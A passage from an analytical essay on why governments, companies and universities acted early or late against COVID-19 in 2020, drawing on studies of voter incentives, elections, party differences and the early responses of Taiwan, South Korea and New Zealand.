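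The memory of 2009 could therefore explain why officials were slow to close schools or frighten the public in February 2020, but it is a poor excuse for failing to buy supplies. Governments had built up stockpiles after 2009 and then let them run down. By April 2020, when everyone wanted to buy at once, 75 countries had restricted exports of medical goods.

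## Political and economic reasons for leaders to delay

Some officials delay because they doubt the threat and fear raising a false alarm. A leader can also believe in the threat but play it down because acting would hurt them more than waiting, and better data would not prevent this kind of delay.

### When acting pays the leader

The rule that a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the threat exceeds C/L assumes that the decision-maker feels the costs and benefits equally, which elected leaders rarely do. If a governor closes the schools, parents have to find childcare the next morning, and they know who gave the order. The deaths that the closure prevents would have come weeks later, among people nobody can identify. If the closure works very well, the epidemic stays small and the closure looks like a mistake. *Pandemic Politics* (Adolph, Amano and colleagues, 2020) describes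 this dilemma for American governors, who had few reported cases in early March and little reason to expect thanks for acting decisively.

Suppose voters blame a leader for a share a of the costs of acting and give credit for a share b of the losses prevented. Acting then pays the leader only if

p > (a / b) × (C / L)

where p is the probability that the threat is real. The next table assumes that voters notice all the costs (a = 1) and that the country as a whole should act at a probability of 5%. The numbers are illustrative.

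| Share of prevented losses that voters credit | Probability at which acting pays the leader |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 5% | 100% |

In the last row the leader gains nothing even if disaster is certain.

Both shares change as an epidemic grows. When hospitals fill up, voters can see what inaction costs, so b rises. When neighbouring governments have closed their schools, a leader who does the same no longer stands out, so a falls. In March 2020 both happened to many governments at once, which may partly explain why so many acted within the same two weeks.

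Few voters would have noticed an order for masks, so a busy minister had no political reason to prioritize one. Fear of blame does not explain why the stockpiles were empty.

### Voters and disaster spending

Evidence that voters behave this way comes from research on floods, storms and earthquakes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. They compared each county's vote for the president's party with federal spending there over the previous three years, separating disaster relief from disaster preparation. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

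The president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote where disaster relief spending rose from $1 to $10 a person. Spending on preparation had no detectable effect on votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage over the next election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the U.S. government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparation. The $15 estimate is an average, and additional projects would probably return less because governments tend to do the most urgent work first.

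Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded direct payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, while relief for whole communities, such as debris clearance, had no measurable effect. They called voters myopic, but found that relief in the last year before an election had much the same effect as relief over the whole three years. Voters also did not reward projects that started and finished within one term, so the lack of reward was not simply a matter of crediting the wrong president.

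Only 0.4% of the spending on preparation went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters undervalue prevention or prefer direct payments. This distinction matters little for a government considering testing capacity or an early lockdown, since both are collective goods.

The long wait for a political reward can explain years of neglected pandemic preparation better than it can explain the delay in February 2020. A flood barrier may stand for decades before a flood, and a stockpile of masks may expire before anyone needs it. But a leader who acted against COVID-19 that month would have seen the results by April, before almost any election.

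### Leaders who played the virus down

Trump gave the clearest public example. On 10 February he said many people thought the virus would go away in April with the heat, and on 26 February he predicted that the country's 15 cases would soon be close to zero. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the 2020 U.S. Presidential Election* (Baccini, Brodeur and Weymouth, 2020) quotes both remarks. Adolph and colleagues add that he compared COVID-19 with flu on 4 March, wrongly said on 6 March that the situation in Italy was improving, and still claimed on 15 March that the American epidemic was under control.

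The journalist Bob Woodward recorded interviews in which President Trump described the virus as deadlier than flu while his public remarks were still reassuring. Trump also told Woodward that he liked to play it down because he did not want to create a panic. So he knew the disease was serious, though he may not have understood how fast cases would multiply.

Avoiding panic is a legitimate aim, but it is hard to separate from a president's interest in a rising stock market. Shortly before the remark about 15 cases, Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, had warned publicly that the virus might severely disrupt everyday life. Share prices, already falling, fell further. The White House could see the market's reaction to her candour within hours, while the benefit depended on what millions of people did over the following weeks.

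Other leaders may have been sincere. When Britain had hardly any known cases, Boris Johnson warned in a speech on free trade at Greenwich that panic over the virus could lead countries to restrict trade more than was medically justified. Milan's mayor promoted a campaign saying the city would not stop, and later admitted that this had been a mistake. Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, is harder to excuse, because he was still calling the disease a little flu and arguing against closing businesses after Italy's hospitals had filled.

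Officials in Wuhan answered to superiors rather than voters. The police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new illness, and the mayor later said he had needed permission from above to release information. In a hierarchy like this, officials who report bad news suffer for it at once, much as politicians do with voters. The incentive can also reverse quickly. National television confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people, and Wuhan was in lockdown within three days because superiors now wanted action.

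### Elections and party loyalty

If leaders delay because they fear voters, those who face an election soon should impose weaker restrictions. Pulejo and Querubín (2021), in *Electoral concerns reduce restrictive measures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested this using the date of the next election and whether term limits allowed the president to run again, both of which were settled before the virus appeared. Leaders who could run again imposed weaker restrictions the closer the election was. Term limits help rule out other explanations because a president who cannot run again has less to lose in an election.

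*Elections and Policies* (2023) follows countries that held elections in the first year of the pandemic and also finds that lockdown-style rules were stricter further from polling day. But the pattern came from poorer countries, less democratic ones and those where people trust one another less. This does not fit well with the idea that leaders held back because they feared voters, since that fear ought to matter most where voters have the most power. Perhaps leaders in low-trust countries doubted that people would put up with restrictions for long. Spending to support the economy did not change significantly before elections.

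*The Approach to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Georgia*, a health policy analysis of the country of Georgia, says the government hesitated to bring back unpopular restrictions before the parliamentary elections of 31 October 2020. Three weeks before the vote, the prime minister said openly that "the political process comes first". An independent study attributed at least 100,000 extra cases and 1,250 extra deaths to the elections, though those figures probably reflect rallies and campaigning as well as the lack of restrictions. Postponing the vote would also have carried a risk, since a government can use an emergency to stay in office.

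In the United States, the governor's party also mattered. Adolph and colleagues recorded when each of the fifty states announced five measures, from limits on gatherings to stay-at-home orders, between 26 February and 23 March 2020. On any given day, a Republican governor was 49.7% less likely than a Democratic one to announce a particular measure (95% confidence interval 24% to 68%). Republican governors announced measures about two days later on average.

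The number of known cases mattered much less than the governor's party. A state with four confirmed cases acted less than half a day later than a state with 426. The party gap also remained after controlling for Trump's share of the 2016 vote, Fox News viewership, hospital capacity and about a dozen other factors, which suggests that governors were not just passing on their voters' views. Tennessee and Kentucky are neighbours, and each reported its first case in the first week of March. Kentucky's Democratic governor declared an emergency immediately and closed bars and restaurants ten days later. Tennessee's Republican governor waited a week to declare an emergency and more than two weeks to close bars and restaurants.

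A two-day delay makes the peak about 59% higher when cases double every three days, and 17% higher when they double every nine. Still, two days is a small part of the whole delay, since no governor of either party announced any of the five measures before 10 March, 40 days after the WHO's alarm. If every governor was equally afraid of closing businesses too soon, that fear could have delayed action by weeks without showing up in a comparison between states, which can only reveal what differed between them.

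Republican governors also had less political cover. Their voters worried less about the virus, and the president, whose support would have protected them, was telling the country not to worry. Dai expects something similar with AI, where companies would also have money at stake.

### Health against the economy

Leaders who delayed usually said they were protecting the economy. That reasoning holds only if waiting keeps business going, which is doubtful in a fast epidemic.

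If infections double every three days before a lockdown and halve every 12 days during it, a government that locks down a week late gains seven days of normal business but needs 2.33 more halvings, or 28 more days of lockdown, to reach the same low level of infections. In general, each day of delay adds h/d days of lockdown, where h is the halving time and d the doubling time.

Waiting still makes sense if there is a good chance that the country will never need a lockdown. Waiting also means less lost business if ministers plan to reopen on a fixed date regardless of infections, though the delay harms people's health. Neither is a strong reason to wait once an epidemic is growing at home and hospitals are going to run out of beds.

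The CDC had made a similar point in its 2007 guidance on pandemic influenza, which Adolph and colleagues quote. It warned that late and uncoordinated measures could cost about as much as well-timed ones and achieve far less. The usual example is from 1918, when Philadelphia held a parade and St. Louis cancelled its own. Deaths peaked at 250 per 100,000 people in Philadelphia and 50 in St. Louis. Two cities are weak evidence, and public health experts in 2020 chose this pair because the contrast was so sharp.

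People also spend less when they are afraid. Baccini and colleagues cite research linking rising case numbers to large falls in spending on services, which led to unprecedented unemployment. Martin noticed that foot traffic fell before lockdowns began. Part of the loss blamed on lockdowns would therefore have happened even if governments had kept restaurants open in late March.

Restrictions were still costly. Closing schools is harder where many children depend on subsidised lunches, and shutting restaurants costs more in a state that relies on tourism. If governors had weighed these costs carefully, the timing of their decisions should reflect them. Adolph and colleagues found that a state's wealth had no significant effect on the likelihood of acting, and dependence on tourism did not account for the gap between the parties. In *The Pandemic Policy U-Turn*, Adolph, Amano and colleagues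 found no evidence that differences in economic conditions influenced when governors began lifting restrictions. But all fifty state economies were in trouble at once, so the differences between them may have been too small to matter.

Leaders faced a political trade-off between protecting health and protecting the economy, even where restrictions did little additional economic harm. Algara, Amlani and colleagues (2022) reported that many American voters in 2020 worried more about the economic effects of restrictions than about public health. Voters could see that a restaurant had closed, but not how many of its customers would have stayed away anyway.

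### Whether delay served the leaders who chose it

Leaders who expected to lose support by locking down were wrong, at least at first. *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) uses a survey that happened to be under way in 15 West European countries in March 2020, when seven of them went into lockdown. It compares people who answered just before the lockdown with similar people who answered just after. Support for the party of the prime minister or president was about four percentage points higher after the lockdown, and trust in government rose by about 3% of the scale.

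Support did not rise with the number of deaths, so Bol and colleagues doubt that people were merely rallying behind their leaders. They think citizens saw that the lockdown was necessary and rewarded the government for it. Closing schools or workplaces did not increase support. But the survey ended on 3 April, after people had seen pictures of the outbreak in Italy, so it cannot show how voters would have reacted to a lockdown in February, when the danger was still a forecast.

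Two other studies suggest that voters were slow to punish politicians over the pandemic. *How COVID-19 affects voting for incumbents* (Morisi, Cloléry and colleagues, 2024) found that in the 2020 French municipal elections, sitting mayors and their parties gained votes in the areas the virus had hit hardest, perhaps because fear drew people to whoever was in charge. In *Being close to an election does not make health more politically relevant*, Acharya, Gerring and Reeves (2021) ran survey experiments in India, Britain and the United States and concluded that voters were unlikely to reward or punish politicians for how they managed the pandemic. They got similar results when they repeated the American survey three weeks before the presidential election.

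Trump is a counterexample if the virus cost him the 2020 election. Baccini and colleagues compared his share of the vote in 2016 and 2020 across nearly 2,600 counties and found that he lost ground where there were more cases. Counties that supported Trump may have taken fewer precautions, which would distort the comparison, so they looked at counties with many meat-processing workers, who were especially exposed to infection for reasons that had little to do with politics. They estimate that with 5% fewer cases he would have won Arizona, Georgia, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and probably the presidency. They found no evidence that a worsening local economy hurt him.

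Studies disagree on whether COVID-19 cost Trump the 2020 election. Noland and Zhang, in *COVID-19 and the 2020 US Presidential Election*, estimate that he would have won the electoral vote if the pandemic had been 30% less severe and tied if it had been 20% less severe. Mitchell (2022), in *Covid-19 and the 2020 presidential election*, found that deaths slightly reduced turnout for Joe Biden in five swing states, so Trump would have lost by more without the virus. *The 2020 US Presidential Election* (2021) reports no evidence that COVID-19 cost him the election and gives more weight to health insurance and the trade war. Luartz, Camatarri and Gallina (2024), in *The determinants of Trump's defeat*, still called the question unclear.

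The disagreement is not surprising, because the combined margin in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin was under 43,000 votes, and a small change in method is enough to reverse a study's result. Even if Trump did lose because of the virus, his remarks in February may not have been the cause. More than half of the American deaths before the election came after late May, and voters had months of other decisions to judge. Gallup put his approval at 49% in late March and 38% at the end of June.

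A leader who thought only about the next few weeks had good reason to avoid a lockdown in early February 2020. The costs were certain, and there is no evidence that voters would have rewarded a lockdown. By the end of the month, with an epidemic in Italy, that reasoning was much weaker. Trump's election was more than eight months away and the virus took only weeks to spread, so playing down the virus could help him only if it faded by itself or voters blamed somebody else.

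European leaders who waited until mid-March did not suffer politically right away. The United Kingdom was among the seven countries in Bol and colleagues' study, and voters who approved of its lockdown on 24 March could not have known about the 23,000 deaths that Hallett estimated resulted from the previous week's delay.

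## Governments that acted early

Taiwan's government had already taken strong measures against the virus when a poll on 17 and 18 February 2020 found that more than 80% of people approved of the health minister's handling of it. European and American leaders could still tell themselves that month that such measures would be unpopular. Kulveit's main example when he argued that failure was avoidable was Taiwan. His argument is stronger if other governments could have done the same, so it matters why a few acted early.

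### Taiwan

On 31 December, the day Wuhan published its notice, Taiwanese officials began boarding direct flights from the city to check passengers for fever before they got off. The first case outside China was confirmed two weeks later. Taiwan had reason to worry. It lies 81 miles from the Chinese coast, 850,000 of its 23 million citizens lived in China, and early models gave it the second-highest risk of importing the virus (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020, *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan*).

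In 2004, the year after SARS, Taiwan's government set up a command centre that links national, regional and local authorities in an outbreak. On 20 January 2020 it activated the centre's epidemic branch under the health minister, who coordinated at least 124 measures over the next five weeks, which Wang and colleagues list by date. Taiwan barred residents of Wuhan from entering on 23 January and all Chinese nationals on 6 February.

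On 27 January 2020, officials in Taiwan linked two weeks of travel records to the national health insurance database, which took one day. Doctors then received an alert if a patient had recently been in an affected area. Officials also tested 113 people for the new virus who had severe respiratory illness and had earlier tested negative for flu. One was positive, which suggested that local spread was still rare.

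Taiwan's government held 44 million surgical masks on 20 January, fewer than two per resident. It banned exports four days later, sent soldiers to work on production lines, and from 6 February let each person buy two masks a week with an insurance card. Daily output rose from about 2.4 million in late January to 5 million by 17 February. The export ban worked partly by leaving other countries with fewer masks, so governments could not all have gained by copying it.

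Taiwan had 30 confirmed cases on 24 February. It had relied on fines of up to $10,000 for breaking isolation and on phone tracking of quarantined people. It had also been lucky. On 31 January it let passengers from the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship on which doctors soon found many infections, go ashore near Taipei. Officials published a list of 50 places the passengers might have visited, and no one the passengers met there turned out to be infected.

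### South Korea

On 17 December 2019, two dozen South Korean specialists worked through an imaginary outbreak in which a family returns from China with an unidentified pneumonia. Shin reports in *South Korea's emergency exercise in December facilitated coronavirus testing, containment* that officials had a testing method by 4 January and began testing suspected cases on 9 January.

On 27 January, when South Korea had four known cases, health officials called representatives of more than 20 companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station. They asked the companies to develop a test immediately and promised quick approval. The Japan Times (2020) dates the first approval to 4 February, while the article *COVID-19 in South Korea* gives 7 February.

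The American regulator also approved the CDC's own test kit on 4 February. When some of those kits proved faulty, the United States had no approved alternative. In South Korea, only one company's kit worked at first, but the government had asked many companies for kits and approved a second on 12 February. If each kit had an independent 50% chance of failing, a country with one supplier would have a 50% chance of having no test, while a country with five would have about a 3% chance.

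Fast approval risked letting inaccurate tests into use, and the head of the American regulator argued that wildly inaccurate tests would be worse than none. South Korean officials approved kits after brief checks, then guarded against inaccuracy by comparing each laboratory's results on its first patient samples with the government's own.

By mid-March South Korea had run more than 290,000 tests and the United States about 60,000. Per resident, South Korea had run about 30 times as many. The early start mattered most in Daegu, a south-eastern city where cases surged in a secretive church in the second half of February. The city tested nearly all of the church's 10,000 local members, with or without symptoms, and about 40% were positive. New cases nationwide fell from a peak of 909 a day to 87 about two weeks later. Getting from the station meeting to an approved kit had taken eight days.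 If officials had called that meeting only after the church outbreak began, infections doubling every three days would have grown about sixfold during those eight days.

The outbreak still overwhelmed intensive care in Daegu, and some experts thought the government should have stopped arrivals from China. *Response to COVID-19 in South Korea and implications for lifting stringent interventions* cautions that the method may not work everywhere. More than two-thirds of South Korean cases belonged to a few large clusters, which investigators could find and test as groups. That is much harder once the virus is spreading widely, as it was in London and New York by March.

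### New Zealand and Vietnam

New Zealand was slower than its reputation suggests. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives 2 February as the date of the country's first ban on arrivals from some regions, around the time the United States restricted travel from China. New Zealand closed its border to arrivals from everywhere on 20 March, 50 days after the WHO declared an international public health emergency. Britain locked down three days later.

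New Zealand confirmed 2,162 cases in all of 2020, fewer than Britain had confirmed by the day it locked down. So although New Zealand's government acted late when measured in days, it acted early when measured in doublings of infections, which let it aim for elimination, meaning no local transmission. The country recorded 25 deaths by the end of the year, about 5 per million people. The totals in *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) work out to 37 deaths per million in Australia and about 1,070 in the United States.

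Vietnam is a useful comparison because it is much poorer and shares a long land border with China. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response places it among the countries that chose aggressive containment. *Governance in Crisis*, a review of how countries governed during the pandemic, cites research finding that Vietnam and New Zealand had much lower mortality than Italy and Spain despite using similar measures. The review attributes the difference to quick decisions and public trust.

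### Earlier epidemics

South Korea's improvement between MERS and COVID-19 is the strongest evidence that experience helps. In 2015 the government reacted slowly to MERS, and 38 people died. *Lessons Learned from Battling COVID-19* reports that the country had also responded poorly to SARS and swine flu, and that many people stopped trusting the authorities to contain an epidemic. The health ministry published a review of its failures in 2016. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* attributes the later policy of rapid testing, contact tracing and public disclosure to lessons from MERS. South Korea's wealth and borders had barely changed by 2020, so reform is the most likely explanation for the improvement.

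South Korea is a counterexample to Yudkowsky's law of continued failure. It responded badly to its small MERS epidemic in 2015, and became competent because of that shock. The epidemic was a warning shot by the broad definition of the term.

Comparisons across countries are less clear. Chang and colleagues studied 91 countries in 2020 and found fewer deaths in those that had more SARS cases in 2002–03. They estimate that a country one standard deviation higher in SARS experience had about 40% fewer weekly deaths. But at least three-quarters of the countries had no SARS cases, so the result depends on a small group of countries, many in East Asia. They also treat each week's data as independent even though the same countries appear every week, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

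Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Why were some countries more successful than others in curbing early COVID-19*, a study of 80 countries. Countries with past epidemics tended to lose more years of life. The two studies measure different things. Chen and colleagues count a country as experienced if it had encountered SARS, MERS, Zika or Ebola, which puts 58% of their countries in that group, including both the United States and South Korea. A government probably learns little from a few imported cases, whereas an outbreak that embarrasses ministers may lead to new laws.

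New Zealand did well without having been through a painful earlier epidemic, so one cannot be necessary, but it may be the most reliable way to get a government to prepare.

### Islands and borders

Boyd and colleagues compared age-adjusted excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict, across 193 jurisdictions in 2020 and 2021. Islands averaged 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, and other countries averaged 194. The five governments that clearly pursued elimination (Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan) averaged −2, while the rest averaged 167. The second comparison overstates the advantage of elimination because the rest include many poor countries. Western Europe averaged 27, so the advantage over rich countries was closer to 30 deaths per 100,000.

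Seven jurisdictions had negative excess mortality over the two years, meaning fewer deaths than expected.

| Jurisdiction | Days closed to all regions | Preparedness score out of 100 | When cumulative excess deaths rose above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 0 | 48.5 | November 2020 |
| Mongolia | 406 | 41.0 | November 2021 |
| Barbados | 0 | 34.9 | March 2022 |
| Japan | 512 | 60.5 | March 2022 |
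| Taiwan | 200 | not scored | June 2022 |
| New Zealand | 709 | 62.5 | April 2023 |
| Antigua and Barbuda | 0 | 30.0 | still below zero at the end of 2023 |

The scores are from the Global Health Security Index. The dates come from a different dataset, which is why Iceland's date looks out of place. Six of the seven places are islands, but Mongolia lies between China and Russia. Three of the seven never closed their borders completely.

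Among islands that closed their borders completely, longer closures were associated with lower mortality, but how soon they closed had no clear relationship with it. Speed may still have mattered, since a country with a later epidemic could close later and still be in time. Low mortality may also explain the longer closures, because a government that had kept the virus out had more reason to stay closed.

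### Capacity, trust and advice

*Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19* (Brown, Dattilo and Rockey, 2025) is the most direct attempt to test the explanations against each other. It uses 2020 data from 162 countries, too few to test all the plausible causes in one ordinary regression. Brown, Dattilo and Rockey instead sampled from millions of possible combinations of factors and estimated how likely each factor was to belong in the model.

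Older populations had more excess deaths, and countries with more sea borders had fewer. The rule of law, a measure of how far people follow and can rely on the rules, had a probability of just under 50% in the simplest version and close to 100% once continents and other characteristics were included. In the simplest version, a country one standard deviation higher on this measure had about 240 fewer excess deaths per million. Similarly, Boyd and colleagues found that among 19 islands with data on corruption, adding corruption to the analysis halved the apparent benefit of long border closures, which was then no longer statistically significant.

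The preparedness score was also a strong predictor of excess deaths in Brown and colleagues' fuller model, but better-prepared countries had more of them. They suggest that countries at greater risk may have prepared more. Adding government policies to the model did not weaken the result for the rule of law, which they take as a sign that carrying out measures well mattered more than which ones governments chose. But they averaged each policy over the year, so a closure in March counted the same as one in October, and the study cannot show what early action achieved. It also leaves out SARS.

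Chen and colleagues examined timing and went too far in concluding that a fast response always works well, whatever a country's income or experience. They noted that Bolivia reacted late and lost few years of life, but they used reported deaths. Boyd and colleagues' estimates for the Andean countries are among the highest in the world, so Bolivia's reported figure is probably far too low. Errors like this could hide a benefit of speed in some countries and exaggerate it in others.

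*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a study of 177 countries, found fewer infections where people trusted the government and one another. If trust caused the difference, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented 13% of infections worldwide, and raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level would have prevented 40%. South Korea did well even though MERS had damaged confidence in its government only five years earlier. High trust at the start was evidently not essential, but a competent response may have rebuilt it quickly.

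None of these comparisons measures whether good advisers reached the people in charge, which was the factor Kulveit placed most hope in. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reviewed 28 countries and found that responses worked best where authority was clear and leaders heeded timely scientific advice. It chose the countries partly by their results, so its reviewers knew which had succeeded before they looked for reasons. Taiwan's vice president was an epidemiologist who gave regular public briefings. British ministers also had scientists advising them, but those scientists were using a doubling time of five days, which was too long. Access to advisers helps only when their advice is right, and South Korea's specialists had practised a month before they were needed.

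### The later record

Governments that succeeded early still had failures and delays. Quarantine facilities in Australia and New Zealand failed several times, and Singapore struggled to control outbreaks in dormitories for foreign workers. The United States and Germany began vaccinating in December 2020, but Australia and New Zealand started in February 2021 and Taiwan in March, and China did not vaccinate on a large scale until the middle of the year. Few people in these places had been infected, so nearly everyone was still vulnerable, but the low number of cases may have made vaccines seem less urgent.

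New Zealand kept its border closed until February 2022, and Taiwan required quarantine until October 2022. Their cumulative excess deaths rose above zero after they relaxed these controls, but by then most people could have been vaccinated. The early response gave the two governments about two years, even if they did not use all of it well.

### What other governments could have done

If the governments that acted early succeeded because of their experience with SARS and MERS, a government facing the first threat of its kind would probably respond as the median government did in February 2020. Governments can improve their chances beforehand if the success came from administrative capacity and expert advice. The two explanations are hard to separate because Taiwan had SARS experience, sea borders, a capable administration and an epidemiologist near the top of its government.

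Much of the preparation that followed the earlier epidemics was ordinary administration, such as a command centre, legal powers, a quick way to approve tests and an annual budget for supplies. A government with no experience of SARS could have done all of it. Most governments had ignored years of advice to prepare, so they probably lacked motivation more than knowledge. For a threat with no smaller predecessor, the median response to COVID-19 is therefore a better forecast than the early responses, though some well-run governments may prepare anyway.

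New Zealand had no painful epidemic to learn from, but it had time to watch Wuhan and Italy before many of its own people were infected. A government would not have that advantage if the threat reached it first or reached every country at once.

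## Companies, universities and sports leagues that moved before governments

A few organisations without voters acted much sooner than governments, but most of the companies and universities that acted before the law required it were only days ahead, in the first half of March 2020. If fear of voters was the main reason governments waited, more of these organisations should have moved much sooner.

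| Organisation | What it did | First binding limits in the same place | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-E-B, a Texas grocer | 2 February: tested its pandemic plan | 2 April: statewide stay-at-home order (earlier in some counties) | 60 days |
| Organiser of the Mobile World Congress, Barcelona | 12 February: cancelled the event | After 10 March: Spain's national measures | At least 27 days |
| Microsoft and Amazon, Seattle area | 4 March: asked office staff to work from home | 11 March: ban on large gatherings | 7 days |
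| University of Washington, Seattle | 6 March: announced an end to in-person classes | 11 March: ban on large gatherings | 5 days |
| National Basketball Association (NBA) | 11 March: suspended its season | No single place, but the Seattle ban dates from the same day | None |

### A grocer and a trade fair

H-E-B buys goods from around the world, and its emergency staff began following reports from China in about the second week of January. On 2 February they compared their 2009 pandemic plan with what was happening there and started on its first step. Justen Noakes, the director of emergency preparedness, gave this account to Texas Monthly in *Inside the Story of How H-E-B Planned for the Pandemic* (2020).

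Unlike British ministers, who accepted assurances about their influenza plan, H-E-B's managers checked theirs against the new disease while they could still change it, which took little more than their time. The Counter's *H-E-B was preparing for Covid-19 when the White House wasn't* contrasts the company's preparations with Donald Trump's claim that the virus was under control. The comparison is fair for supplies and testing but not for closures, because a grocer sells more food when people stay at home. Preparing for an epidemic therefore also served H-E-B's business.

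The article on H-E-B's early preparation is based on the account of the company's own managers, who gave it in March, when it was already a success story. KSAT (2020), a San Antonio television station, reported that a state representative summed up the article as "H-E-B for president". Nobody profiled companies that ran the same exercise for scares that faded, or grocers that did nothing, so H-E-B's case shows that early preparation was possible but not how common it was.

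The Mobile World Congress, a large telecoms trade fair, was due to open in Barcelona on 24 February. Its organiser, the industry association GSMA, at first reported minimal impact from the virus and promised extra cleaning. Exhibitors then began to withdraw, including Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone, BT and Nokia (Binnie, Rosemain and Busvine, Reuters, 2020) and Sony, Amazon and LG (*Mobile World Congress cancelled amid coronavirus crisis*, ITPro, 2020). On 12 February GSMA cancelled the event for the first time in its 14 years, citing global concern about the outbreak and worries over travel, but still described Barcelona as safe and healthy (GSMA, 2020).

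Nearly all known cases were in China, and each exhibitor was deciding whether the trip was worth the risk to its staff and the bad publicity, not forecasting an epidemic in Spain. A trade fair also loses value as exhibitors leave, so one withdrawal makes the next more likely, even among companies that think the danger is small. The cancellation may still have prevented infections, because the fair would have brought in visitors from across Europe in the last week of February, and the infected travellers who reached Spain probably came mostly from elsewhere in Europe.

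### Seattle, 28 February to 23 March

Washington's governor declared an emergency on 29 February, the day after researchers found the state's first known local case. Amazon had restricted business travel to China since late January, and it now asked staff to put off other non-essential trips. On 2 March, Business Insider reported that some Microsoft employees thought their company was doing too little. The next day, Amazon told staff that a colleague who had gone home ill on 25 February had the virus (Soper and Yin, 2020, *Amazon's U.S. workforce has its first confirmed case of coronavirus*).

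Several large technology companies asked their Seattle-area staff to work from home before the law required it, but soon after the county health department recommended it. On 4 March the department asked employers to let as many people as possible work from home, "recommending, but not requiring" the change, according to Public Health – Seattle & King County's *New Public Health Recommendations to Slow the Spread of Coronavirus* (2020). Microsoft asked its staff to do so the same day. Amazon followed late that evening, basing its decision on the county's guidance, according to the Seattle technology news site GeekWire. Salesforce, Facebook and Google gave similar instructions within about a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft, Google and others tell Seattle staff to work remotely* (2020).

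On 6 March the University of Washington became the first American university to announce an end to in-person classes. The state had about 75 confirmed cases. The university's president, Ana Mari Cauce, said she was acting out of caution and was not claiming that classrooms were unsafe. Young (2020), in *Universities in Washington State Halt In-Person Classes Over Coronavirus Concerns*, reports that she and her colleagues made the decision before they learned that a staff member had tested positive. Seattle University made a similar announcement within hours. But Cauce's letter, in My Ballard's *UW suspends in-person classes for the rest of the quarter*, shows that she had consulted public health officials and that she let sports events go ahead.

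The governor imposed the first binding limits on 11 March, banning gatherings of more than 250 people in the Seattle area. The county added conditions for smaller events. The Daily Herald's *Inslee bans events of 250 or more, to stifle coronavirus* notes that the ban did not force schools or businesses to close. On 23 March the governor announced a stay-at-home order, which gave non-essential businesses until the end of 25 March to stop operating on site, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Washington State Issues "Stay Home — Stay Healthy" Order* (2020).

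If infections had kept doubling every 3.4 days, as they did early in the outbreak, they would have grown fourfold in the week between the companies' emails and the ban on gatherings, and nearly fiftyfold in the 19 days between the emails and the stay-at-home order. Growth slowed, partly because many people and employers had already changed their behavior.

The NBA, North America's main professional basketball league, suspended its season on 11 March, quickly after a player tested positive but not early in the outbreak. The WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic that day, and the ban around Seattle already covered sporting events. NBA teams play in many cities, so the league's timing can't be fairly compared with any single government order.

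### How much people changed without orders

A fast-growing outbreak both frightens people and leads governments to issue orders, so a fall in shopping after an order may have little to do with the order. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, separated the effect of fear from the effect of orders using phone location data on visits to more than 2.25 million American businesses between March and mid-May. They compared businesses on either side of a legal border within the same commuting zone, an area where people live and work. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under a stay-at-home order, but Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa were not.

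Their model has the form

ln(visits) = business effect + (zone × week) effect + b × order + c × local deaths

The business effect accounts for some shops always being busier than others. The second term accounts for anything that affects a whole commuting zone in a given week, such as alarming news, so b measures the difference between places with and without an order.

In a simple version without the zone term, orders appeared to cut visits by about half. Including the term reduced the estimated effect to about 7%. The estimate was almost the same whether the neighbouring area never had an order or issued one later. Visits fell about 8% when governments imposed orders and rose about 5% when they lifted them.

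Total visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and the week of 12 April. A shop that began with 100 visitors a day would have had about 41 by then with an order and about 44 without one. Goolsbee and Syverson attribute 7 points of the 60-point fall to orders, a larger share because they measure the effect against normal trade. On either calculation, most of the fall had other causes. People also avoided crowds. Visits to the busiest fifth of businesses in each industry fell by more than 70%, compared with about 45% for the quietest fifth, and visits fell further where more people had died.

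*Association between mobility patterns and COVID-19 transmission in the USA* (Badr, Du and colleagues, 2020) covers the 25 counties with the most confirmed cases in mid-April, leaving out the one that includes Seattle because its outbreak had started earlier. The researchers counted trips from mobile phone data and divided each day's total by the January average for the same day of the week. By 17 April, trips had fallen to 35% of that average in New York City and 63% in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston.

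Americans began making fewer trips in early March, before California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March. The decline started 6 to 29 days before state orders, according to CIDRAP. Local orders explain part of this gap, since they came about a week before the state ones on average. But in Orleans and Jefferson parishes in Louisiana, people cut their trips for weeks without any local order.

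Badr and colleagues also compared trips with the growth of new cases 11 days later, roughly the time an infection takes to show up in the statistics. Their growth ratio divides the logarithm of average daily cases over the last three days by the same figure for the last seven, so a value of 1 means that cases are steady. Across all 25 counties,

growth ratio ≈ 0.88 + 0.24 × (trips / normal trips)

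With normal travel the ratio is 1.12 and cases grow, but when trips fall to half of normal, it is 1.00. The correlation was above 0.7 in 20 of the 25 counties. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because trips and case growth both fell during weeks when people also began washing their hands more and keeping their distance, which phone data cannot show. According to *Evaluating the policy of closing bars and restaurants in Cataluña*, the team later extended its data to September and found that the link disappeared after April.

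### What "voluntary" leaves out

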